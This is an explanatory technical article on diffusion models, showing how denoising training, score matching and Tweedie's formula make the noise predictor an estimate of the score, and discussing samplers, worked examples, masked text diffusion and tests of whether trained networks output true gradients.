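# Diffusion models as learned score functions, and what that says about their internal states

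## What a diffusion model computes, and what a score is

A diffusion model generates images, sound or other data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. At its core is a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, using ideas from non-equilibrium thermodynamics. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that it could produce high-quality images. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) lists its present uses as images, video, proteins, molecules, physical fields and, increasingly, language. Text needs a variant of the method because nobody can add a small amount of noise to a word. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes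 a version for discrete data that replaces the noise with random jumps between symbols. The gradients that define a score need continuous data, and images are the usual example.

### Adding noise and taking it away

The forward process turns a clean image into noise, and it involves no learning. To every colour value of every pixel it adds an independent random number from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. With x for the clean image, ε for noise of variance one and y for the result,

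y = x + σε.

The number σ (sigma) is the noise level. Many models also shrink the image as the noise grows, which keeps the overall spread of the values steady. Their formula is y = ax + bε, with a² + b² = 1. Dividing by a recovers the simpler formula with σ = b/a, so the two versions differ only in scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels, numbered by timestep. With their settings, a falls to about 0.006 at the last timestep, where almost nothing of the image remains. A computer can make the noisy image for any timestep in one calculation, without making the earlier ones.

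Training uses this shortcut. Each round picks an image, a timestep and a sample of noise at random, mixes the image and noise in the proportions for that timestep, and feeds the mixture and the timestep to the network. The network predicts the noise, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. The network uses the same weights at every timestep. It counts as a denoiser because its noise prediction also gives an estimate of the clean image, (y − b × predicted noise)/a.

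To generate an image, a sampling program starts with pure noise, which it passes to the network to get a noise prediction. It subtracts a small share of the predicted noise (2 per cent at the noisiest step, in the settings of Ho and colleagues), rescales the result slightly, adds a little fresh noise and calls the network again at the next lower noise level. The program works in small steps because estimating the clean image all at once would give a poor picture. Many clean images could lie behind the same very noisy input, and the estimate blurs them together. Ho and colleagues' models needed 1,000 calls per image, but later samplers need far fewer. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) also derives a variant that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the final image.

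Ho and colleagues tracked the estimated clean image across the generation steps and found that large-scale features appeared first and details last. They also interrupted the generation of a face and finished it several times from the same half-made image, with different fresh noise each time. Versions that branched off at the very start differed a great deal, while those that branched off later shared pose, hair colour, facial expression and the presence or absence of glasses, even when a person could not have seen any of these in the half-made image. The noisy image therefore fixes such properties early, but this doesn't show what the network's hidden layers do with that image.

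Many current text-to-image models use flow matching, a close relative of this recipe. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), the noisy input is y = (1 − u)x + uε, where u runs from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise, and the network learns to predict the "velocity" ε − x. Subtracting u times the velocity from y gives the clean image x, and adding (1 − u) times the velocity to y gives the noise ε. A network that predicts velocities is therefore also a denoiser, and whatever holds for noise prediction also holds for it after a change of formula.

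### Density, gradient and score

A probability density assigns a number to every possible image, high where images of the kind being modelled are common and low where they are rare. The log-density is the logarithm of that number. The gradient of a function is the list of its slopes, one for each variable, and it points in the direction the function rises fastest. The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the image. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the score has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, and together they point from that picture towards more probable ones.

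One Gaussian variable is enough to show how this works. If x has mean m and variance v, its log-density is −(x − m)²/(2v) plus a constant, and the slope of that is

score = −(x − m)/v.

A Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 4 has a score of −1 at x = 9, +0.5 at x = 3, and zero at the mean. The sign gives the direction toward the mean, so a negative score points down and a positive score points up. Adding independent Gaussian noise with σ = 4 raises the variance to 4 + 16 = 20, and the score at x = 9 shrinks to −0.2, which still points toward the mean. Each noise level has its own density and therefore its own score, and a diffusion model has to estimate all of these scores.

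Learning the score is easier than learning the density. A density must add up to one over all possible images, and no computer can carry out that sum. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that the score avoids this problem because the unknown total enters the log-density as a constant, and the slope of a constant is zero. Knowing the score everywhere is still enough to determine the density, because adding up the slopes along a path from one image to another gives the difference between their log-densities.

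Noise also helps because real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel arrays. Elsewhere the network has almost no training data to learn from, so it would give poor directions to an image that starts there. Strong noise spreads the data out, so the network can learn useful directions even far from any photograph. But it also washes out detail, and Lai and colleagues note that a model with only a high noise level produces blurry samples. Sampling therefore steps down through many noise levels, using the scores at high noise to bring the sample into the right region and those at low noise to supply the detail.

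The score enters the generation loop described above when the forward process is reversed. Song and colleagues wrote the forward process as an equation for a particle that drifts and jitters, and used a 1982 theorem by Brian Anderson to derive its exact reversal. The designer chose the drift and the strength of the jitter, so the only unknown in the reversed equation is the score at each noise level. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) expresses each generation step as the sum of a linear term in the current image, a score term, and noise. The loop of Ho and colleagues has this form, with the predicted noise in place of the score. This works because the ideal noise prediction, divided by σ and with its sign reversed, is exactly the score of the noisy data, as a short proof shows.

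That statement describes the ideal predictor, which a trained network only approximates. It also doesn't specify whether the data are the finite training set or the wider population behind it. The two have different scores, and a network that matched the training set's score perfectly would only reproduce training images.

### The network and its parts

The mathematical definition of the score does not determine how to build a network that estimates it. The two dominant designs are the U-Net and the diffusion transformer. *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) covers both among the architectures behind modern image and video synthesis.

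The U-Net came from medical imaging, where Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015, *U-Net*) designed it to outline cells and cell membranes in microscope pictures. Its first half, the encoder, passes the picture through layers that compute weighted sums over small neighbourhoods of pixels. At intervals it halves the resolution and doubles the number of channels, which are the separate quantities the network keeps at each position. The second half, the decoder, reverses these changes to return to full resolution. Between the two halves is the bottleneck, where the grid is coarsest. Diffusion researchers call its activations h-space. In the smaller models of Ho and colleagues, which made 32-by-32 pictures, the bottleneck grid has 4 by 4 positions.

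A U-Net also has skip connections, which copy the encoder's outputs to the decoder layers of the same resolution. Ronneberger and colleagues included them because the coarse layers take in wide context but lose exact positions. Information about the image can therefore bypass the bottleneck, so anyone interpreting the bottleneck can't assume that h-space contains everything the output depends on. The U-Nets in diffusion models also feed a code for the timestep into every block of layers and, at some resolutions, use self-attention, an operation through which each position collects information from all the others.

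*Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture used in large language models. This diffusion transformer cuts its input into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), and passes the tokens through a stack of identically designed blocks. The timestep and the class label, such as "golden retriever", control how strongly each block scales and shifts its values. A last layer turns each token back into a patch of predicted noise. Resolution stays the same across all blocks, so there is no bottleneck, and findings about h-space have no obvious counterpart. *DiTailed* (2026) describes a shift from U-Nets to diffusion transformers and then to multimodal versions that process text and image together, but much of the work on hidden layers dates from the U-Net years.

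Most of these networks work on compressed images rather than pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a smaller array, called the latent, and the other restores the image. They then trained the diffusion model on latents alone. To create an image, the diffusion model generates a latent, and the restoring network runs once at the end to turn it into pixels. In Peebles and Xie's set-up, a picture with 196,608 colour values becomes a latent of 4,096 numbers. Such a model estimates the score of noisy latents, so "more probable" means more probable as a latent. Some recent models work directly on pixels again, including HiDream-O1-Image, which *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) cites.

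In text-to-image generation, a separate text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors. Rombach and colleagues fed these into the U-Net through cross-attention, in which each image position computes how relevant each text vector is to it and takes in a mixture weighted by relevance. *Lens* (2026) takes its text vectors from GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters, and feeds them to a transformer that works on latents. With a prompt, the score becomes a conditional score, which is the gradient of the log density of images that match the prompt.

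In practice, samplers usually exaggerate the prompt's effect through classifier-free guidance. As Peebles and Xie summarise it, the sampler obtains one noise prediction conditioned on the prompt and one without it, then adds s times the difference between them to the unconditional prediction. Setting s = 1 gives the conditional prediction, and a larger s goes past it. People find the pictures made with a larger s better, but the update to the image then no longer follows the network's own estimate of the conditional score.

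### Activations, and what it would take for them to mean something

An activation is a number that a hidden layer produces when the network processes an input. Unlike weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with the input. A language model processing a sentence, or a classifier processing a photograph, produces one set of activations for that input. A diffusion model processes its image once per step, so generating one picture produces a set of activations at every noise level. In Peebles and Xie's largest model, with the smallest patches, each of the 28 blocks outputs 256 tokens of 1,152 numbers. That is about eight million activations per pass, not counting intermediate results inside the blocks, and about two billion over the 250 sampling steps they used. An ordinary sampler discards the activations after each step and passes only the partly denoised image to the next.

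There are two separate questions about a trained diffusion model. The first is which function it computes from input to output, meaning whether the arrows are a score and, if so, the score of which distribution. Researchers can answer this from outside the model by feeding in noisy images and comparing the outputs with a formula. The second is how the hidden layers compute this function. Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the other, because a U-Net and a diffusion transformer can train on the same images towards the same score while having no layer in common.

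Much of the literature on hidden layers uses the phrase "semantic meaning" for a connection between a layer and something a person would recognise in the picture, such as glasses on a face. Some claims made with this phrase are much stronger than others.

The weakest claim is that the property is readable, meaning that a simple auxiliary model can predict from the activations whether the face will have glasses. This shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, and the noisy input image may already have contained the same information.

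It is harder to show that the property is steerable, meaning that an experimenter can make glasses appear or vanish by changing the activations during generation, while leaving the rest of the face mostly unchanged. Such a result shows that the activations affect the output. But the change may push the network into a state it never reaches by itself, and the result would then be little help in explaining how the network produces glasses in ordinary generation.

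The strongest claim is that someone has traced the computation. This means identifying, for a specific unit or direction in activation space, what in the input sets its value, which later layers use it, and how the picture changes without it. For a diffusion model, the account must also specify the noise levels at which it holds, because the same unit receives nearly pure noise at the start of generation and an almost finished picture at the end.

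## Why predicting noise amounts to estimating a score

Before anyone built a diffusion model, statisticians had a way to fit the score of a distribution from samples. They also had a formula, dating from the 1950s and 1960s, for the best guess at a clean signal given a noisy one. Together these show that the ideal noise predictor is a rescaled version of the score.

### Score matching and its expensive term

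Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, wanted to fit models that give a density only up to an unknown constant. The score does not contain that constant, so he proposed bringing the model's score as close as possible to the score of the data. With s(x) for the model's score and p for the density of the data, the quantity to minimize is

J = ½ E‖s(x) − ∇log p(x)‖²,

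where E is the average over the data and ∇ is the gradient. Nobody can compute J in this form, because ∇log p(x) is the unknown.

Integration by parts removes it. In one dimension, multiplying out the square gives three terms. The average of ½s² needs only the model and some samples. The square of the true score does not depend on the model, so it can't affect which model wins. That leaves the average of s × p′/p, where p′ is the slope of p. Taking the average multiplies by p, which cancels the denominator and leaves the integral of s × p′. Integration by parts turns this into minus the integral of s′ × p, provided that s × p fades to zero far from the data. The result is

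J = E[½s(x)² + s′(x)] + constant,

and samples are enough to estimate every term that matters.

For example, if Gaussian data have mean m and variance v, and the model's score is −k(x − m) with k unknown, then the slope of the score is −k and J is ½k²v − k plus a constant. J is smallest at k = 1/v, the correct value. Without the slope term, the best k would be zero, which corresponds to a flat density. Hyvärinen showed that his method gives the same answer as maximum likelihood for Gaussians.

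In d dimensions the slope term becomes a sum of d derivatives, one for each component of the score with respect to its own variable. Hyvärinen's models had simple formulas for these derivatives, and his image experiment used grey patches of 8 by 8 pixels. A deep network for 32-by-32 colour pictures has 3,072 such derivatives. The usual method of differentiating a network gives the derivatives of one output per pass, so computing the exact sum would take thousands of passes for each picture in each round of training. Mirafzali and Marinescu mention a later variant that estimates the sum from random directions. Hyvärinen's theorem also assumes that the data have a differentiable density, which photographs lack if they fill only a sliver of pixel space.

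### Regression on the added noise

Pascal Vincent avoided both problems in 2011 by estimating the score of the data with Gaussian noise added, instead of the score of the clean data. The *Tutorial on Diffusion Models for Imaging and Vision* (2024) reproduces his proof. As before, y = x + σε is the noisy image, but p(y) is now the density of noisy images at noise level σ. This density is smooth even if the clean data are a few isolated points.

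For a known clean image x, the noisy versions of it form a Gaussian around x, with log-density −‖y − x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The gradient of that with respect to y is −(y − x)/σ², which equals −ε/σ. The training program drew ε itself, so it knows this number exactly. Vincent's loss asks the network to match it:

E‖s(y) + ε/σ‖².

We would like to minimize E‖s(y) − ∇log p(y)‖², and Vincent's loss has −ε/σ in place of ∇log p(y). When both squares are expanded, E‖s(y)‖² appears in each, and the squared targets don't depend on the network, so only the cross terms need comparing. As in Hyvärinen's argument, p(y)∇log p(y) = ∇p(y), so the average of s(y) · ∇log p(y) over noisy images is the integral of s(y) · ∇p(y). The density p(y) is the average, over clean images x, of the Gaussian densities p(y|x). Its gradient is therefore the average of their gradients, each of which is p(y|x) times −ε/σ.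 This makes the integral equal to the average of s(y) · (−ε/σ), which is the cross term in Vincent's loss. The two losses therefore differ by a constant, and the same function minimizes both.

This loss contains no derivative of the network, so evaluating it takes only one pass per noisy image. Multiplying the network's output by −σ gives a noise prediction and turns the loss into the squared error between predicted and actual noise, divided by σ². Ho and colleagues train with this same loss, except that they weight the noise levels differently.

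At a single noise level, Mirafzali and Marinescu's expression for the constant reduces to d/σ² − E‖∇log p(y)‖², which is positive for any real data. Even a perfect network therefore has a positive training loss, because the same noisy image y can come from different clean images with different noise, and no function of y can predict which. Since the constant depends on the unknown score, the loss alone does not show how far a network is from the ideal.

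Vincent proved his result for one kind of autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012) extended it to a very large family of estimators. *Generative Modeling with Denoising Auto-Encoders and Langevin Sampling* (2020) proved that the reconstruction loss and the score-matching loss are equivalent in general. The 2012 paper also explains that the method recovers the density of the data after the noise has smoothed it, not the original density.

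### The best guess at a clean image

The older result concerns a person who sees y and wants to name the x behind it with the smallest possible average squared error. The best answer is the mean of all clean images that could have produced y, each weighted by its probability given y. Statisticians call this the posterior mean and write it E[x|y]. For Gaussian noise it has a striking form:

E[x|y] = y + σ²∇log p(y).

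*Generalized Compressed Sensing for Image Reconstruction with Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2024) includes a short proof of the formula. We can write p(y) as the integral over x of p(x) times a Gaussian density centred at x. Differentiating both sides with respect to y multiplies the Gaussian by (x − y)/σ². Dividing both sides by p(y) then gives ∇log p(y) on the left and the average of (x − y)/σ² given y on the right, which is (E[x|y] − y)/σ². Rearranging gives the formula.

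The earlier Gaussian example provides a check on the formula. When noise with σ = 4 is added to data with mean 5 and variance 4, the score at y = 9 is −0.2, so the formula gives 9 + 16 × (−0.2) = 5.8. The standard textbook method, which shrinks the observation towards the mean, gives the same number. It multiplies the observation's distance from the mean by the signal's share of the total variance, so the estimate is 5 + (4/20) × (9 − 5) = 5.8. The implied noise is 9 − 5.8 = 3.2, or 0.8 in units of σ, and −0.8/4 is the original score of −0.2.

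According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, Herbert Robbins published an identity of this kind in 1956 and credited the example to Tweedie, so it is now called Tweedie's formula. Miyasawa gave the Gaussian version in 1961. *Neural Empirical Bayes* (2019) explains that the result surprised people because the formula needs only the distribution of the noisy observations. A statistician who knows the noise level and the density of what she observes can compute the best estimate of a clean sample without having seen one or knowing how clean samples are distributed.

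*Solving Linear Inverse Problems Using the Prior Implicit in a Denoiser* (2020) stresses two easily missed features of the formula. The gradient is that of the noisy density, not the clean one. The correction also reaches the optimal estimate in a single step at any noise level, although it looks like one step of an iterative gradient climb. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) takes another derivative to get a second-order version, which relates the denoiser's Jacobian to the curvature of log p.

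Vincent's theorem follows almost immediately from Tweedie's formula. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the target given the input. For the target −ε/σ, that average is −E[ε|y]/σ, which equals the score by Tweedie's formula.

### How the two lines met

In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues described generation as a chain of small random steps, without using scores. They trained the chain by raising a lower bound on the probability it assigns to the training data. In 2019, Yang Song and Stefano Ermon trained one network to estimate scores at many noise levels, using Vincent's loss. They generated images with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a sample a little way along the score and adds fresh noise. They ran it at each noise level in turn, from highest to lowest.

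Ho and colleagues connected the two in 2020, starting from the chain. Each step of their chain is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, and the mismatch between two Gaussians of equal spread depends only on the squared distance between their means. When they wrote the mean of each step in terms of a noise prediction, every term of the 2015 bound became a squared error in the predicted noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on the timestep. They then set the weights to one, which gave Vincent's loss with a different weighting.

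Song and colleagues then showed that both methods approximate equations in continuous time. Yao and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, work through the limit as the steps become smaller and more numerous. The forward step of Ho and colleagues multiplies the image by √(1 − β) and adds noise of variance β. For small β, the square root is about 1 − β/2, so in the limit the image drifts steadily towards zero while noise perturbs it. Song and Ermon's forward process adds noise without this drift.

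### Running the process backwards

Both forward processes have the form

dx = f dt + g dw,

where f is the drift, dw is a tiny independent Gaussian kick and g sets its strength. Anderson's reversed equation passes through the same distributions in the opposite order:

dx = [f − g²∇log p] dt + g dw̄, with time running down,

where w̄ is a fresh source of noise. The deterministic alternative, which Song and colleagues called the probability flow, also passes through the same distributions:

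dx/dt = f − ½g²∇log p.

The score appears in both, with a coefficient that differs by a factor of two. Yao and Zhang's derivation shows where the score comes from. Random kicks spread out a cloud of particles, one for each possible image, because more particles leave a crowded place than enter it. The density changes exactly as it would if there were no kicks and each particle moved at velocity −½g²∇log p, directly away from the more crowded region. The identity ∇p = p∇log p lets us write the spreading term as a drift. So the cloud's density changes as if the particles moved at velocity f − ½g²∇log p, and running that velocity backwards in time undoes the noising.

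This accounts for the deterministic equation. A sampler that adds fresh noise on the way back spreads the cloud again, so it needs another ½g²∇log p to cancel the extra spreading, for a total of g²∇log p. Intermediate amounts of noise also work. If the added noise has strength ηg, the coefficient of ∇log p is (1 + η²)/2 times g². Yao and Zhang also interpret the forward process as steepest descent in a space of probability distributions.

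All these samplers would produce the same distribution at each noise level if the score were exact and the steps infinitely small. The deterministic samplers follow smooth paths that never cross, while the noisy ones follow ragged paths. With real networks, according to Mirafzali and Marinescu, fresh noise shrinks errors that have built up earlier but makes finite steps less accurate.

The sampling loop of Ho and colleagues is a stepwise version of Anderson's equation. One step reads

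new x = (x + β × score)/√(1 − β) + √β × fresh noise.

At the noisiest timestep β is 0.02 and the score is very nearly minus the predicted noise, hence the 2 per cent that the sampler subtracts there. For the simplest forward process, y = x + σε, the probability flow is even easier to read. There f is zero and g² is the rate at which σ² grows, and the equation reduces to

dy/dσ = −σ∇log p(y) = E[ε|y].

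To lower the noise level by a small amount, the sampler subtracts that amount times the ideal noise prediction, then computes a new prediction.

### Noise, clean image or velocity

Given y and the noise level, you can compute any of these quantities from any other with simple arithmetic. The table covers the general noisy image y = ax + bε, and a hat marks an estimate. Mirafzali and Marinescu credit the fourth row, "v-prediction", to Salimans and Ho in 2022. The last row is flow matching, where a = 1 − u and b = u.

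| Network output | Clean image | Noise | Score of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise ε̂ | (y − bε̂)/a | ε̂ | −ε̂/b |
| Clean image x̂ | x̂ | (y − ax̂)/b | (ax̂ − y)/b² |
| Score s | (y + b²s)/a | −bs | s |
| v, an estimate of aε − bx, with a² + b² = 1 | ay − bv | by + av | −(by + av)/b |
| Flow velocity w, an estimate of ε − x | y − uw | y + (1 − u)w | −(y + (1 − u)w)/u |

Flow-matching papers often put noise at time 0 and data at time 1, which flips the sign of the velocity to x − ε. Apart from the sign, the flow-matching target is the velocity of the probability flow for this mixture of image and noise. A flow-matching network outputs the right-hand side of the deterministic equation directly, whereas a noise predictor's output needs to be converted first.

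The choice of output changes the training but not the ideal function. An error in the noise prediction produces an error b/a times as large in the clean image and 1/b times as large in the score. With y = x + σε, squared error on the clean image therefore counts a given mistake one hundredth as heavily as squared error on the noise when σ = 0.1, and a hundred times as heavily when σ = 10. A network with limited capacity and one set of weights for all noise levels will trade off accuracy between those levels differently depending on the target.

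Some conversions also become unreliable at the ends of the range. At Ho and colleagues' last timestep, where a is about 0.006, recovering the clean image from a noise prediction magnifies any error more than 150 times. The target v, which is the noise at the clean end, becomes minus the clean image at pure noise (a = 0, b = 1), so it avoids this problem. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) treated the scaling of inputs and outputs, the loss weighting, the training noise levels and the sampler as separate choices. Mirafzali and Marinescu report that it showed each can be tuned independently.

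### An example with two data points

Suppose the data consist of only two numbers, +1 and −1, each with probability one half. Adding Gaussian noise gives a density made of two equal bells, centred at +1 and −1 and both of width σ. (*Elucidating the Design Space* writes the noisy density of any finite training set in the same way, with one bell per example.)

Someone who observes y must weigh the two possibilities. The bell at +1 is exp(−(y − 1)²/(2σ²)) and the one at −1 is exp(−(y + 1)²/(2σ²)), up to a shared factor. Their ratio simplifies to exp(2y/σ²), so the probability that x was +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−2y/σ²)). The posterior mean is this probability minus the probability of −1, and that difference is a standard function, the hyperbolic tangent:

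E[x|y] = tanh(y/σ²), and therefore score = (tanh(y/σ²) − y)/σ².

At y = 0.5 the two noise levels give scores of opposite sign.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that x was +1 | 0.982 | 0.562 |
| Denoised estimate, E[x given y] | 0.964 | 0.124 |
| Training target −ε/σ if x was +1 | +2 | +0.125 |
| Training target −ε/σ if x was −1 | −6 | −0.375 |
| Score, the weighted average of the two targets | +1.86 | −0.09 |

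With little noise, an observation of 0.5 almost certainly came from +1. The target for −1 is three times as large, because −1 is three times as far away, but it arises less than 2 per cent of the time, so the average points up towards +1. With heavy noise, +1 is only slightly more probable than −1. The larger target for −1 outweighs that difference, so the average points down.

The shape of the density leads to the same conclusion. At σ = 0.5 the density has two peaks, close to +1 and −1, and at the point 0.5 it rises to the right. At σ = 2 the peaks have merged into one at zero, and the density at 0.5 rises to the left. The peaks merge at σ = 1, where the slope of tanh(y/σ²) at zero stops exceeding 1. The score at 0.5 changes sign slightly earlier, at σ of about 0.95. So a score that points towards more probable inputs need not point towards the nearest data point, or towards any data point.

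Jumping straight to the denoised estimate from y = 0.5 at σ = 2 gives 0.12, a value that never occurs in the data and the one-dimensional counterpart of a blurred picture. Following the probability flow from the same point leads to +1, which does occur in the data. In one dimension, particles in the flow cannot overtake one another, so each keeps its rank, and we can trace a path without solving the equation. About 59 per cent of the noisy density lies below 0.5 at σ = 2. The point with the same rank is near 0.36 at σ = 1 and near 0.53 at σ = 0.5, and it approaches +1 as the noise vanishes. The particle first moves towards zero, while the noisy density has a single broad peak, and turns back towards +1 once that peak has split in two.

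### What the theorem assumes

The network is ideal only if it minimizes the loss exactly. Hyvärinen's proof that his own method's estimate converges to the truth also requires an optimizer that finds the global minimum, and he warned that there may be several local minima. Training a deep network does not guarantee finding the global minimum. The loss is also a poor guide to how close the network is to that minimum. In the two-point example at σ = 2 and y = 0.5, the noise was either −0.25 or +0.75. The ideal prediction is about 0.19, but its mean squared error is still about 0.25, so someone who saw only that loss could not tell whether the network was ideal or poor.

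The theorem identifies the best of all possible functions, but training is limited to those that one architecture can represent using the same weights at every noise level. If the true score is not among them, the best available function is the one closest to it in average squared error. The derivation does not guarantee that this function is the score of any distribution.

In practice, the loss is averaged over noisy images that the forward process makes from a fixed training set, so its exact minimizer is the empirical score, not the population score. Inputs that the forward process almost never produces carry almost no weight in this average, so the loss barely constrains the network's output there. If a sampler's errors carry it into such a region, the theorem gives little assurance that the network's output is close to the score.

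The argument also depends on the form of the loss and the noise. Minimizing squared error makes the denoiser predict the mean. With absolute error it would predict the median, which in the two-point example is +1 for every positive y, and Tweedie's formula could not recover the score from that. The noise must also be Gaussian with a known level, though Mirafzali and Marinescu report that most denoising models lose only a little quality if the network does not receive that level as an input, because the level can be almost determined from an image with thousands of noisy values. They report that the deterministic sampler DDIM is an exception and fails without this input.

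Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, point out that even the exact score can become unstable as the noise goes to zero, since the data distribution may have no smooth density. In the two-point example, the score at y = 0.5 grows without limit, roughly as 0.5/σ². The paper, like others in the field, stops its analysis at a small positive noise level.

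No trained network meets all these conditions, but a small error in the score can cause only a limited Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the distribution of samples. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when they coincide. To calculate the limit, we average the squared error of the estimated score over noisy images, multiply it by g², and add it up over all noise levels. The divergence is at most half this total, plus a term for the small mismatch between the forward process's endpoint and the pure noise from which sampling starts. This bound applies to the reverse equation with fresh noise and infinitely small steps. However, Khelifa and colleagues prove that a large score error does not imply bad samples.

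### Text, where there is no gradient

The random jumps that corrupt text replace one symbol with another or with a blank, at rates that the designer fixes. Probability has no slope between separate symbols, but reversing the process still requires exactly one unknown quantity. Mirafzali and Marinescu state the rule: if sequences jump from x to y at a rate Q(x, y), then in reverse they must jump from y to x at the rate

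Q(x, y) × p(x)/p(y).

Reversing time makes this plausible. Per unit of time, a share p(x) × Q(x, y) of all sequences jumps from x to y. In reverse, the same share jumps from y to x. Dividing it by p(y), the share of sequences that start at y, gives the reverse rate, Q(x, y) × p(x)/p(y). The known factor Q corresponds to f and g, and the probability ratio p(x)/p(y) replaces the score.

Meng and colleagues introduced the "concrete score" in 2022 as the list of values p(y)/p(x) − 1 for all neighbours y of x. If one symbol has probability 0.8 and its only neighbour has probability 0.2, the concrete score is −0.75 at the common symbol and +3 at the rare one. As with the ordinary score, the sign shows which state is more probable, and any unknown constant factor in p cancels. On a grid of closely spaced numbers, the value for the next point up is approximately the spacing times the slope of log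 p, so dividing by the spacing recovers the ordinary score as the grid gets finer.

*From Denoising Diffusions to Denoising Markov Models* (2022) extends Vincent's theorem, the equivalence between denoising and score matching, from Gaussian noise to arbitrary state spaces, as long as the corruption is a Markov process with known rules. A network can therefore learn the ratios by learning to restore corrupted text.

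Masking is the clearest case, and according to Mirafzali and Marinescu it has become the most effective variant for text. Each word independently turns into a blank with probability r. Compare a sentence that has a blank in one place with the same sentence that has the word "cat" there. Their probabilities share every factor except those for that position, and the ratio works out as

p(with "cat")/p(with blank) = ((1 − r)/r) × probability of "cat" given the visible words.

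The factor in front is known, and equals 1 when half the words are blank and 1/9 when nine tenths are. The network only has to supply the token posterior, which is the probability of each possible word given the words it can see. This probability does not depend on the noise level. Training uses a weighted cross-entropy, where the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct word.

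A token posterior is richer than a Gaussian denoiser's output in one respect, because it gives a whole distribution for each position and not just a mean. But it treats positions separately. If two blanks could be "New York" or "Los Angeles", filling both in the same step can produce "New Angeles". Mirafzali and Marinescu note that such errors grow as the number of steps falls. The order of filling matters as well. A pretrained masked model solved under 7 per cent of Sudoku puzzles at first, and about 90 per cent when it started with the cells that had the widest gap between their two most probable values.

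Some newer language models represent each word as a short list of continuous numbers. Sigma, which has versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters, learns 16 numbers per token and adds Gaussian noise to them. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe it as competitive with masked and word-by-word models on mathematics and coding. In such a model, the score is again the gradient of a log-density, and Tweedie's formula holds unchanged.

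## Whether a trained network's output is a true gradient

The score is the gradient of a single function, the log-density, but most vector fields are not the gradient of any function. An ordinary U-Net or transformer outputs a separate number for every colour value, and its design doesn't force these numbers to be the partial derivatives of one function. Training pushes the output towards a gradient because the ideal output is one. But every real network has some error, and that error can make its output a vector field that is not the score of any density.

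Two conditions distinguish gradients from other fields. The first is that the integral around any closed loop is zero. If we treat the log-density as a height above the space of images, the integral adds up the changes in height along the loop, which cancel because the loop ends where it started. The second is that the Jacobian is symmetric at every point, meaning that raising input j changes output i at the same rate as raising input i changes output j. Both rates are the same second derivative of the height. For a smooth field defined everywhere, each condition implies the other. For a 32 by 32 colour image, symmetry requires 4.7 million separate equalities at every input and noise level, and the training loss enforces none of them directly.

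### Loops and Jacobians in trained networks

Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, checked both conditions. Their main model was a lightweight U-Net with 1,000 timesteps, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. They also trained the same network on 8-by-8 latents. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used existing pixel and latent models. Models they trained from scratch behaved similarly.

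The result of a loop integral depends on the loop, so they built loops in three ways. The Brownian path is a random walk that leaves a noisy image and returns to it after 1,000 steps. Halfway round, each value has moved by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5, while the noise in the image never exceeds 1, so the path passes through inputs unlike any in training. The rotation path groups the noise values into pairs and rotates each pair through a full circle. Rotating two independent Gaussian values leaves their joint probability unchanged, so every point on the loop is as typical a noisy image as the first. The projection path joins several noisy versions of one clean image. In high dimensions these lie on a thin shell, and a straight line between two of them cuts through the inside, so they push each point on the line back out to the shell.

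The loop integrals were not zero in either pixel or latent space. To judge their size, Vuong and colleagues divided them by the linear term that the reverse equation adds to the score, and the ratio was also clearly different from zero. Testing the local condition on the full Jacobian would have taken too much computation, so they picked 64 outputs and 64 inputs at random and computed that 64-by-64 part for 256 noisy images at each timestep. They found that entries that should have been equal were not.

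The loop test alone would leave some doubt, because the paper plots absolute values, in which numerical errors can't cancel, and describes no control run on a field known to be a gradient. Such a run would show how much of the integral comes from adding up finite steps along a jagged path. The Jacobian test involves no path, and a single pair of mirrored entries that differ is enough to rule out a gradient. Together, the tests make a good case that these networks do not output the score of any density. The models were small, so the tests don't show how large the violation would be in a large image generator.

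When a trained network's output is not a true gradient, the cause has to be the network or its training, because the exact score at each noise level is by definition the gradient of that level's log-density. Sarkar (2026) also proves, in *Score Shocks*, that the equation for how the exact score changes with the noise level never creates rotation (curl) in a field that starts without it.

### The Wasserstein gradient flow reading

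Vuong and colleagues conclude that "score learning" is the wrong description of diffusion training. They propose one based on Wasserstein gradient flow, which treats a whole distribution as a point in a landscape and asks how its particles should move so that a chosen quantity falls as steeply as possible. For a forward process with drift −x, the quantity is the average of ½‖x‖² plus the average of log p. The first part is small when the particles are close to the origin, and the second when they are spread out. Steepest descent gives a particle at x the velocity

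−x − ∇log p(x),

which is the velocity of the probability flow for this process. On this reading, the network learns a velocity field by regression and the sampler runs it backwards, so there is no need for Anderson's theorem on reversing random processes.

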